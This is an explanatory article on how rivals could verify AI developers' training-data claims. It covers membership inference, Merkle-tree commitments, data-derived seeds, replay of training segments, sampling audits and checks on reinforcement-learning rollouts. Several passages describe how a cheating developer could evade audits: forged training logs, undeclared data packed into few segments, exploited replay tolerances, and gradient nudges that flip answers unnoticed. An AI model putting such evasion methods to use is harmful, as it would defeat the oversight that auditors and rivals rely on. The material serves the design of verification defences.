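# Verifying training-data claims between rivals: committed training records, several independent auditors, and undisclosed models

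## Training-data claims and why rivals doubt them

A training-data claim is an AI developer's statement about the data used to train one of its models, including which texts or images it used, how many, and of what kind. Verifying the claim means giving an outside party grounds to believe it other than the developer's word. The problem belongs partly to cryptography and partly to machine learning, and it borrows a good deal from arms control. Its central definition dates only from 2023.

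Suppose developer A releases a large language model and declares the dataset it was trained on. A kept a record of the training run, divided into 10,000 consecutive segments. A rival, B, which may be a company or a government, suspects that A also used undeclared data, such as text generated by B's own model or a library of hacking manuals. B can send questions to A's finished model. If A publishes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour, B can download those too. But B cannot see the training. A could end the dispute by handing everything over, but it relies on its data and methods to compete.

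Several such disputes broke out in 2026, mostly over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February Anthropic alleged that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had distilled its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026), and a month later IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations about OpenAI's newest model. China also seems to suspect US developers, judging by Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

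Even an accurate count of exchanges shows only that somebody collected Claude's answers, not that a particular model was trained on them. Firmer evidence tends to come from people who had no reason to hide anything. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. One was a 2024 study in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the result and published the dataset, which is how outsiders know about it.

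### What the finished model can show

B could test A's model directly with a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given item was in the training set. The test works because models usually predict text from their training set slightly better than comparable new text.

Even strong tests usually distinguish training data from outside data only modestly better than chance. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to measure how well the strongest tests work. They scored each test by the probability that it ranks a random training item above a random outside item, where 0.5 is chance. For models trained for one pass over a dataset of normal size, scores ran from 0.547 to 0.699. Scores exceeded 0.7 only under unusual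 conditions, such as a second pass over the data. Each test also required 128 reference models of the same design as the target, which B could hardly afford to train for a frontier model. The results don't clearly predict how well the tests would work on larger systems, because the experiments stop at a billion parameters and vulnerability did not rise or fall steadily with size.

Even with a better score, B would have trouble proving its claim. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser must show how rarely the test flags items that weren't in the training data. To do that, B would need to know how A's model would have behaved if A had left the item out. B can't train that model because it doesn't know the rest of A's data and couldn't afford the run. A common substitute is to try the test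 on text written after A stopped collecting data. But newer text has different dates and topics, so the test may be separating old text from new instead of detecting what A trained on.

In some cases, B can prove that A trained on its data. Suppose B adds a random nine-digit number to each document it publishes, and accuses A only if the true number is among the 1,000 that A's model rates most likely out of the billion possible. If A never used the document, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Watermarks in the text work on the same principle. These methods protect only data that B marked before A collected it, and A can't use them to prove that it didn't train on a document.

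Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, where the model reproduces a long passage word for word, but there is reason for more caution here. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and retrained from scratch. Retrained models still completed about 40% of the passages after exact deletion, and about 1% after a stricter filter that also removed partial matches. Many had near-duplicates in the data, and others were simple patterns that any model could continue. Reproducing a long, unusual passage is therefore still good evidence that A trained on some version of the text, though perhaps not on B's copy. More worrying for B, the same team built fine-tuning datasets that shared no long run of words with a target text but still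 taught a model to recite it.

A model owner can also answer a positive membership test with a forged training log that omits the disputed item, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes.

### What rivals rely on instead

The usual basis for a training-data claim is the developer's own report. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observe that such claims rest on "trust and reputation", with customers and regulators assuming that well-known companies would not lie. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) say that academic readers are in much the same position, since they must either trust a published result or repeat the training.

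Developers often report little about their training data, so rivals have few claims to assess. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gives developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute are among the areas where developers are most secretive.

"What did you train on?" also covers several different claims, and a competitor would use each of them differently.

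| Claim | What it would tell B | Why A might misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion of a given item | A carried out promised safety training, or used the corpus it licensed | To save the cost of the training |
| Exclusion of a given item | A did not copy B's text, or did not train on the questions of a public test | To keep the benefit of protected or forbidden data |
| Total amount of data | How large the effort was, and whether A stayed under an agreed limit | To avoid oversight by under-reporting, or to claim more work than it did |
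| Kind of content | Whether A is building a particular ability, such as writing cyber-exploits | To hide the ability |
| Compute used | How close A is to the frontier, and what the next model may cost | To hide the scale of the run, for instance by starting from an earlier model's weights |

Inclusion is the easiest to prove, because A needs to produce only one entry from its records. Exclusion is a claim about every entry, so A can't prove it from incomplete records. The strictest version is "this dataset and nothing else". *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would need to check claims of this kind. Suspected distillation adds another difficulty, because B can't list every sentence its model might have produced for A and so has to ask about a kind of content.

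### The record and its fingerprint

In each gradient step of training, the software takes a small batch of data, calculates how to change every weight to reduce the prediction error on that batch, and changes them all slightly. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. The training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. Choi and colleagues, for example, trained a small model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which makes 18 segments. A's training has 10,000 segments and 10,001 checkpoints, including the starting weights W₀ and the finished model.

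The training transcript is the full record: the data in the order of use, the code and settings, the random seeds (the numbers that determine every supposedly random choice) and the checkpoints. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that a single checkpoint may take terabytes, so A's transcript would fill ten petabytes or more. It also contains nearly everything A wants to keep secret from B.

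A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. This lets A publish a commitment, a value that fixes the record without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that the published value reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that A cannot later pass off different contents as the ones it committed to. A hash alone is binding but not fully hiding, because if B can guess the file, it can hash its guess and compare. Practical schemes therefore add a random string that A keeps secret until it reveals the record.

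One hash of the whole transcript would force A to reveal all of it in order to prove anything about a part. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four data items, A hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the Merkle root, remains:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
               /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)       h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /       \             /       \
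   h1=H(d1)  h2=H(d2)    h3=H(d3)  h4=H(d4)
```

A publishes only the root. To prove later that d3 is on the list, A hands over d3, h4 and h12. The checker hashes d3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. The checker learns nothing about d1, d2 and d4 beyond hashes. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the length of the list. For any of A's 10,000 segments, 14 are enough, and for any of a billion documents, 30 are. Choi and colleagues suggest such a tree so that a developer need reveal only the data a check requires.

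Proving that an item is absent from the list is harder than proving that it is present. A can open the whole list, or it can commit to the list sorted by hash and show the two neighbours between which the missing item would fall. The proof still rules out only an exact copy, because moving one comma in a document changes its hash.

A developer can also commit to a false record, because a commitment fixes the record's contents without verifying them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about data, code, settings and hardware that a developer attaches to the hash of a model file, so that a user can confirm the statements belong to that exact file. The developer can still sign a false dataset name. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a step-by-step training ledger and acknowledges that an auditor can confirm that the ledger is intact, but not that the training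 took place as recorded.

### Who might cheat

The technical papers call the developer the "prover" and the party that tests its claim, here the auditor, the "verifier". Both Shavit and Choi and colleagues treat the developer as a covert adversary, one that gains from breaking the rules but does so only if it expects to keep looking compliant. This is a weaker opponent than one that cheats whatever the risk, so even an imperfect test can deter it. Suppose A gains G from an undetected lie and loses L if exposed, and an audit catches the lie with probability p. A expects to gain from lying only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, that is, if p is below G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter A. A government that expects no real penalty has a small L, so deterring it takes a p close to 1.

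Shavit argues that a developer who breaks the rules might also be willing to spend double to escape detection, so a check on training data can't assume that a forger will try to save computing power. Proof-of-learning, an older line of work that settles who owns a model, guards only against forgers who use less computing power than the original training took.

The auditor is also a risk. The protocol of Choi and colleagues gives the auditor the data, weights and code, and assumes that the auditor will keep them safe. That assumption might be acceptable for a domestic regulator, but not for an auditor who works for B or B's government and might be a spy. Shavit considers oversight within states and also between them, where the prover may have government hackers who can attack hardware, software and supply chains, and may force several of its companies to take part in one hidden run. He still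 finds a precedent for cooperation in the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

### What a proof has to achieve

Choi and colleagues call what B wants a Proof-of-Training-Data. It consists of a procedure for the developer, a procedure for the auditor and an agreed form of supporting record, and it must meet two requirements. If A trained on the declared dataset and followed its procedure, the auditor accepts with high probability. If A declares any other dataset, the auditor rejects with high probability, whatever computationally feasible forgery A attempts. Both requirements are probabilistic, partly because hardware adds small random errors to every training run and partly because the auditor's checks involve chance.

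For a protocol that relies on transcripts, the definition has two conditions. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that could not have come from the training A describes, such as invented intermediate weights. Uniqueness means that A cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights if A trained on it honestly. Without some restriction on the permitted runs, A could easily violate uniqueness by declaring that its "random" starting weights happened to equal the finished model and that no training was necessary. Choi and colleagues prevent such tricks by deriving the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset.

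They do not claim to have fully met the definition. Their methods are heuristics, and any check that takes much less compute than training is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. An audit can therefore support some of the table's claims much better than others. An auditor has a fair chance of noticing that A hid a tenth of its data, but very little chance of noticing one copyrighted novel.

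An auditor could check the claim more thoroughly by rerunning A's entire training and comparing the results. Shavit projects that training a model with a trillion parameters would take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or some 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for a year at full theoretical speed. The auditor would have to repeat all of that computation to check one claim. If three rivals each insisted on their own check, the total, including the original training, would be four times the computation needed to train the model once. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing this way would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined.

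Besides being expensive, a rerun would require the auditor to have A's secrets. The hardware errors would also make an honest rerun drift away from the recorded weights over the length of the run. Even a perfect match would not show that the transcript was true if A had broken uniqueness, because rerunning a well-chosen false transcript would also end at the right weights.

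## Fixing the data and the starting point before training

A training record written after the run is weak evidence, because A already knows the final weights, W*, and can work backwards from them. A could forge a record that starts at W*, starts close to it, or uses data designed to push the weights towards it. Choi and colleagues warn that statistical checks on whether the starting weights look random are too loose to rule out starting weights chosen to help the forgery.

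The scheme derives the starting weights and the data order from the dataset, so a developer can't change its account of the data without also changing the starting weights.

### A seed made from the data

A hashes every item in its dataset, from the first item d1 to the last item da, and joins the hashes end to end (the symbol ∘ below). It adds s_rand, a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the whole string again. The result is the seed s:

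```
s  = H( H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ … ∘ H(da) ∘ s_rand )

W0 = Gr(s)     the starting weights
S  = Gp(s)     the order in which the items enter training
```

Gr and Gp are public pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, always the same sequence for the same seed. A holds back the last few items in the order S as a validation set, so that the auditor can later compare them with the items A trained on.

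The auditor can recompute s from the item hashes alone, without reading the data, and then check the starting weights. Checking the data order requires a statistical test, which works because models tend to fit text unusually well just after training on it. For each item in a sample from one segment, the auditor measures how much the model's predictions improved during that segment and compares the result with the median for the whole training set. If A had used a different order, about half the sampled items would exceed the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so by chance only about once in 570 tries. The test can place an item in a segment but not at an exact position within it, so A has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

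Suppose A trained on a million answers copied from B's model and now wants to declare a dataset without them. Removing the answers changes the seed, as would changing one bit of one document. The new seed gives different starting weights and a data order that looks random relative to the old one. A's real checkpoints therefore start from the wrong weights and show signs of learning the data in the wrong order. To support the false claim, A would need a genuine training run on the smaller dataset, from the new starting weights, that happened to finish at W*.

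A would also struggle to design data that steers the new run there. To make an item that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, A must know what the weights will be when the run reaches that item. But adding the item changes the seed, and therefore the weights at every step. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a gap for data that would push almost any set of weights the same way, though nobody currently knows how to make such data.

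Choi and colleagues argue informally that an honest run from a different start would almost never reach W* by luck. The units in a neural network's hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. With a random start, ordinary training is equally likely to produce any of these arrangements of the final model. If the arrangements lie far apart, the chance of landing near the one in W* is negligible.

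The argument depends on this assumption and is not a proof. It fails for linear models, where every starting point leads to nearly the same final weights, and for degenerate datasets, such as one whose correct answers are all zero. The assumption seems reasonable for large language models, and an auditor can test it on a given model by rearranging the units and measuring how far the weights move.

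The value s_rand has a legitimate use, which is to let a developer run several experiments on the same data. A would gain little by trying all 2³² possible values (about 4.3 billion) before training. A could compute all the resulting seeds with little compute, but learning what model each one produces takes a full training run. Before training, A can only choose a seed by its visible properties. For a model with a billion weights, the best of 4.3 billion random starts would have a cosine similarity to W* of roughly 0.0002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

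A could control where a very small number of documents go. With 10,000 segments, about 43 of the 32-bit seeds would put two chosen documents in the final segment, but the chance that even one seed would do so for three is less than 1%. B is protected by the compute needed to train from each seed, not by the 32-bit limit, because A can get as many more seeds as it likes by adding a space to some document.

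A more serious limit of the seed is that A can derive it honestly from the declared dataset and then mix in undeclared batches during training. The starting weights and the order of the declared items will still pass the auditor's checks. Choi and colleagues classify this as data addition, and the auditor needs to recompute parts of the run to catch it.

### The commitment and its date

A newer design covers more than the data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, have the developer publish one value before training begins:

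```
h_commit = H( H(arch_spec) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(W0) )
```

The symbol ∥ again means joining end to end. The training specification, arch_spec, is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's layers, the rule for updating the weights, the numerical precision, the batch size, the seed for shuffling the data and the way the chips exchange results. A keeps the specification private and publishes only its hash. The design is still a proposal, and the estimated time to a working proof of concept is about 36 months.

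A can also attach promises to the commitment, such as limits on the amount of computation, the number of steps or the share of data that a public classifier flags. Later proofs can show whether the run stayed within these limits, which A set before it knew the outcome.

The date of the commitment matters more here than in the scheme of Choi and colleagues, because in the newer formula A chooses the shuffling seed and W0 can be any set of weights. If A could publish h_commit after training, it could choose initial weights and a data order that support its claims. Even if A commits before training, it could start from an older model's weights. But A can combine the two schemes by deriving the shuffling seed and W0 from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues require, and then committing to the result.

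B also has to believe the date of the commitment. A hash on A's own website wouldn't persuade B, because A could backdate the page. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a public ledger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a notary that records the hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the training rules. A could also send the hash straight to B, which would learn nothing from a properly hidden commitment and would have its own record of when the hash arrived. A public ledger also ensures that every auditor sees the same value. The ledger should tie each commitment to one numbered run. Otherwise A could publish commitments to both an honest dataset and a false one, and later open whichever suits it.

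Even with a reliable ledger, a timestamp shows only that the record existed by a certain date, not that training hadn't already happened. A might train in secret in March, publish a commitment in April and pretend to begin in May. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues partly address this problem with what they call a genesis proof. After A has published h_commit, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset, and A must carry out one full training step on them from W0 and prove that it did so correctly. Without this, they write, the commitment is a "signed declaration of intent". But the proof covers only one step, which A could perform in May even if it had already trained the model in March.

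B could get stronger evidence if it chose s_rand after A had committed to the data. The starting weights would then depend on a number that A didn't have in March, so any genuine run from those weights must have begun later.

A second deadline falls at the end of the run. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a system for checking outsourced training, set out the sequence:

1. The customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the training rules and the information needed to replay the run.
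2. The provider trains the model.
3. The provider posts a commitment to its checkpoints and final weights on a blockchain.
4. A random draw selects the parts of the run that a committee will replay.

If the draw came before step 3, a dishonest provider could prepare good evidence for the selected parts and invent the rest. The system suits a customer who is paying someone else to adapt an existing open model. There, the customer chooses the data and the provider is the suspect, whereas A both chooses the data and is the suspect. Su and colleagues' system also doesn't provide the privacy A would need for the data during a dispute.

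### Data that the model makes as it trains

All of this assumes that A has its data before training starts, which isn't the case in reinforcement learning. There, A gives the model a problem, the model writes several attempts (called rollouts), and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, and the updated model writes the next round. Most of the training text therefore doesn't exist until the run is under way. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or other online training, because the developer can't hash unknown data into a seed.

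The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. This is a large gap, because they describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to what frontier models can do, though they still consider pre-training, the initial training on a large body of existing text, the biggest block of computation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a sense of how much data reinforcement learning involves. Its developers audited their reinforcement-learning run every one to three days, and each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 task environments. The records included text, the results of the model's tool use, errors and rewards.

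Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large sets. A hashes the first set into a seed, trains on the set in the order the seed determines, then makes a new seed from the second set and continues from the current weights. This works if each set is large enough that A can't search through the possible orders. Ten items used one at a time have only 3.6 million orders, which A could conceivably try.

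This scheme works poorly for reinforcement learning. If A uses a whole round of attempts in one gradient step, their order has no effect, because the step averages over all of them. A also knows the current weights when it assembles each new set, so it knows some of what it would need to design data that steers the model. Hashing a set also doesn't show where its contents came from. A could put answers from B's model into a round and declare them as its own model's attempts, which is what B suspects.

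Committing to the process that generates the data is more promising. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that A fix the random seeds and settings with which the model samples its words. Together with the model's current weights, these determine the text of each attempt, so the auditor can check that A's stored attempts match. A would also commit to the scoring rule and to the frozen reference model that many methods use to keep the new model from drifting too far. Because a trained model that does the scoring would need its own training record, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where fixed tests can score the answers.

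This could expose text borrowed from B, since B's model would almost never produce the exact words that A's weights and seed would generate. But it works only if the computation repeats bit for bit, because a small rounding difference can change one word, which can change every word after it.

One large run has already used looser checks of this kind. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with attempts written on computers that belonged to outside contributors. The contributors might have picked easy problems or used a cheaper model, so the team took both choices away from them. It assigned the problems with this seed:

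```
seed = node address · step + number of submissions for this step
```

A validator could repeat the selection to check that a contributor had worked on the right problems. Each contributor also had to commit to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while generating text, every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The validator ran the finished text through the correct model and compared the numbers, which took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the text. Making the commitments slowed contributors by about 1%. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar check that uses a 4-byte summary for each token and rejects attempts from outdated or modified checkpoints.

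These checks tolerate small differences between chips, so they are easier to use than exact replay, but they are weaker against A. A could pass the hidden-state test with text from B's model by running that text through its own model afterwards. To catch this, Jaghouar and colleagues also checked the probability the model assigned to each token, because text from a different model tends to contain too many unlikely tokens. A could respond by keeping only those of B's answers to which its own model already assigns a high probability.

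The checks also protect a developer from its contributors, but B needs protection from the developer. In INTELLECT-2, the validator and the training computers were trusted. B's auditor would have to do the validator's job and would need access to every version of the weights that produced an attempt. The servers that distributed those weights kept only the latest five versions, so an audit after the run would need a separate archive.

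If A commits to each round of attempts and scores before using them, it at least can't rewrite the record later. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a chained ledger for reinforcement learning that stores a hash of the weights before and after every update. The ledger and a replay of the task environment together show that nobody altered the stored record and that the recorded interactions can be reproduced. They don't show that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

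Waiting until the end would be worse, because the finished model may show little trace of the problems A used. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that problems the original model already handled well often cause only weak updates. If A didn't commit to those problems during the run, an auditor may be unable to identify them reliably afterwards.

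### Restarts and changes of plan

Ordinary pre-training rarely follows one fixed plan either. Some changes are easy to accommodate because A can describe them in advance. One example is a curriculum, in which the model sees different kinds of data at different stages. Choi and colleagues allow the generator Gp to follow a randomised curriculum or repeat the data over several passes, so the seed can still set the order. Akgül and colleagues let a developer commit to quotas for each pass, such as a maximum number of examples in one language, and then prove that its batches stayed within them.

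An unplanned change needs a new commitment. Suppose A finds after segment 4,000 that its model is weak at mathematics and wants to double the mathematical text. It could commit to the current checkpoint and the data for the rest of the run, derive a new seed and continue. It should also list the items it has dropped, or its original dataset will include text that the model never saw. B should check small, late amendments more closely, since A chose that data knowing the weights and had fewer possible orders of the data to search.

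Hardware failures are simpler, provided A can resume exactly where it stopped. To do that, A must save the weights, the running averages of past updates that common training methods keep, the position in the data order, and the state of the random-number generators. Su and colleagues keep the running averages with the checkpoints for this reason, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require A to commit to all of this information if the auditor will replay the run from widely spaced checkpoints.

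A restart is more suspicious when the reason is that training went badly. If A returns to an earlier checkpoint and skips some data, the final model no longer comes from the run A committed to. A could also try several continuations and publish only the record of the one it prefers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the developer to publish a chain of hashes as training proceeds, so a second attempt would show up as a branch from an earlier point. The auditor could then ask A to account for the abandoned branch too.

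For this to work, the hashes must cover the training updates and leave out details that don't affect them. An early version of the ledger in *Auditability Is Not One Property* also hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates produced different hashes. The corrected version hashes the step number, the gradients, and the weights before and after each update. If A's hardware reproduces the computation exactly, A can then restart after a crash, repeat the same steps and get the same hashes.

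## Checking a transcript by recomputing samples

If A trained on batches that it left out of the record, neither the commitment nor the seed would reveal it. An auditor can check for this by rerunning a sample of segments on the declared data and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

### Replaying one segment

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this method to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer keeps a transcript with a checkpoint every k steps and hashes of the data. The auditor then checks a segment as follows:

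1. Load the recorded weights at the start of the segment, W(t).
2. Confirm that the data A hands over match the hashes in the record.
3. Run k training steps on those data with the recorded settings, which gives new weights W′(t+k).
4. Measure the distance between W′(t+k) and the recorded weights W(t+k), and reject the record if it exceeds a tolerance δ.

The auditor can start anywhere because a training step depends only on the current state of the run and the next batch. For the same reason, verifying one segment doesn't verify the segments around it, so A could present genuine segments from one run and release the model from another. Su and colleagues prevent this by requiring one committed sequence of checkpoints that starts at the declared weights and ends at the released model. Each segment must end at the checkpoint where the next begins.

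To choose a tolerance, the auditor needs to know how far apart two honest results can be. Jia and colleagues measure this with a normalised reproduction error:

```
ε(t)   = d( W(t+k), W′(t+k) )     error in replaying one segment
d_ref  = d( W¹(T), W²(T) )        distance between two unrelated models
‖ε‖    = max ε(t) / d_ref         normalised reproduction error
```

Here d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, such as Euclidean distance. W¹(T) and W²(T) are the final weights of two models with the same design and dataset but different random starting weights and data orders. The formula divides the largest error over all segments by d_ref, the distance between those two models. The result is 0 if every replay was exact, and 1 if the worst replay ended as far from the record as the two models are from each other. The tolerance δ must be above the largest error an honest record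 produces and well below d_ref.

Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps and replayed it with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The normalised error was 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time but 0.955 when they replayed the whole run, so the honest rerun ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. An auditor therefore can't verify A's training by rerunning all of it and comparing the final weights. Saving a checkpoint at each pass through the data, every 390 steps, was enough to keep the error well below 1.

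### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor replays n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose 1% of A's 10,000 segments are false and the auditor replays 100. The chance of catching A is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only five segments are false, the chance falls to about 5%.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
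|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 5 | 5% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |

If A trained on 10 trillion tokens, each segment covers a billion, so five segments hold 5 billion tokens. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, would fill 16 segments, and 100 checks would miss all of them 85% of the time. A 5% chance of detection deters A only if it would lose about 19 times as much from exposure as it gains.

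Replaying 100 segments takes 1% of the original computation. For the trillion-parameter model in Shavit's projection, that is 40 H100 chips working for a year, compared with 4,000 for the original training. The auditor also receives up to 200 checkpoints, which may be terabytes each, and the data for every segment it opens. Those segments contain 1% of the dataset if A uses each item once. If A made 200 passes over the data, in a new order each time, an auditor that opened 1% of every pass would expect to see 87% of the dataset.

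Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared the sampling formula with real runs. They trained small models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters on particle-physics and image data, and simulated a cheat who skipped the last part of the training and committed the last genuine checkpoint again for every skipped segment. Under the formula, an auditor who replays ten segments should miss a run that is 10% fabricated at most 35% of the time. The measured rate was 31% to 49%, depending on the type of model, with 45 runs for each type. It fell to 2% to 4% for runs that were 30% fabricated, and no run passed when half was fabricated. But if a cheat tampered with only one segment, the auditor would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of drawing it.

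The same team tested whether an auditor could check statistics the developer reports for each step, such as the size and spread of the gradients, instead of recomputing the training. These statistics exposed some kinds of tampering but not fabrication, because the cheating developer copied them from its own genuine training and added a little noise. The detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Replay rejected every run whose training labels had been altered, since the altered data affected every segment. Nguyen and colleagues did not directly test training on undeclared data.

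Their full procedure would take too much compute for B. Replaying the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds for each submission, but the auditor also trained its own reference model to set the tolerance and calibrate the statistical test. In total, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once.

Jia and colleagues have the auditor replay the segments in which the weights changed most, rather than a random sample. This suits a dispute over ownership, because a thief might train a new model briefly and then join that record to a stolen model, leaving one very large jump in the weights where the two meet. In their experiments, a random sample would have found the jump with probability 1/390, while replaying the largest change in each pass found it reliably. But undeclared text need not change the weights unusually fast, so B's auditor needs random checks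 as well. Later work has also produced forgeries that pass replay.

### Drawing the sample after the commitment

The auditor must draw the sample after A has committed to the whole run, including the finished model, or A could falsify only the segments it knew were safe. A must also have no way to influence the draw. Suppose the selection depended only on a hash of A's record. A could change something harmless in the record, see which segments the new hash selected, and repeat until the sample contained no false ones. Even with 100 false segments, this would take fewer than three attempts on average. Su and colleagues derive the selection from this seed:

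```
seed = H( "audit" ∥ root of final model ∥ root of checkpoints ∥ ρ_post )
```

The last term, ρ_post, is a public random value that appears only after the developer has posted its commitments. It could be the hash of a later block on a blockchain, for example. The developer can't predict this value, so trying out different records in advance doesn't help.

If the auditor waits until the end to select segments, A must keep every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the developer commit to each pass through the data as it finishes. The auditor then draws segments from that pass, and the developer deletes the other checkpoints. In their experiments, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. But if the auditor has a fixed number of draws, A can count them and falsify the rest of the run without risk after the last one.

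Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same small probability, so that past selections can't be used to predict later ones. If that probability is 1%, A's auditor would replay about 100 segments, usually give or take 10. Nguyen's team has not yet built this version. In their experiments, they selected the segments at the start of each run, which made no difference only because the simulated cheats didn't use the selection.

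### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A graphics chip splits long sums into many parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the timing. The small errors from each training step carry over into the next.

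A can evade sampling by concentrating undeclared data in a few segments. The auditor also has to tolerate some difference between the recorded and recomputed results, so if the tolerance is loose, A can instead spread the data thinly over many segments.

Nguyen and colleagues show how loose a tolerance can become. They divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so if A skips a segment and submits the same checkpoint for both ends, the error is 1. Their image classifier's calculations were not exactly repeatable, so the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one fabricated run, the auditor sampled a segment in which the cheat had performed only the first 35 of 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

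Longer segments make the problem worse, because honest errors have more time to grow. Su and colleagues measured this with an attack that adds a small push towards a wrong answer to each gradient, as strong as the tolerance allows. They aimed it at 100 test items on which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. When the auditor compared the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, the attack changed this share of the answers:

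| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B (language) | BERT (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

An ordinary benchmark would probably miss such changes. In a separate test on ResNet, all ten targeted attacks succeeded, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues' own system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient lists how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly. The auditor replays the segment, then calculates the gradient on one batch twice, once with the final weights from the replay and once with the recorded ones. It ranks the differences by size and compares them with limits at about two dozen percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The highest percentiles would show a large change to a few weights, which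 a single overall distance could hide. The limits are based on differences measured in honest runs on ten types of graphics chip, multiplied by three as a safety margin.

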